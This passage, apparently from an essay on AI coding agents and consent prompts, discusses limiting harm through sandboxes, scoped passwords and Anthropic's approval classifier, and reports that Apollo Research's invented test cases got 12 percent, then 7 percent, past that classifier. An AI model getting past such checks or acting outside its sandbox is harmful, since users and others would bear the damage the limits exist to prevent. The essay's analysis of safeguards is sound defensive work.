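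The remaining remedy is to limit the harm that can follow a switch, as US law did when it capped credit card over-limit fees. For agents, the limits might be a sandbox, backups, or passwords that give access only to what the task requires. Developers seem to want this. Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them grant more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, developers called for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

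Some products already have fixed limits. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. But a determined user can switch from auto mode to a mode with no checks. A classifier is also a weaker limit than a sandbox. When the British company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented cases, 12 percent got through at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. A sandbox protects only if someone has configured it correctly, and a strict one stops the agent from doing useful work.

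Willis noticed that such limits also make leaving the default a better choice, so fewer people have a good reason to stay in it. Unlike the over-limit cap, a limit on the damage an agent can do would leave the maker's motive to seek consent intact, because the maker earns from use, but users who gave in would risk much less harm. If limits kept the worst accident below $10,000, the prompts would cost more than they saved in every row of the table. The limits would also have to cover damage to other people, which users have the least reason to prevent.
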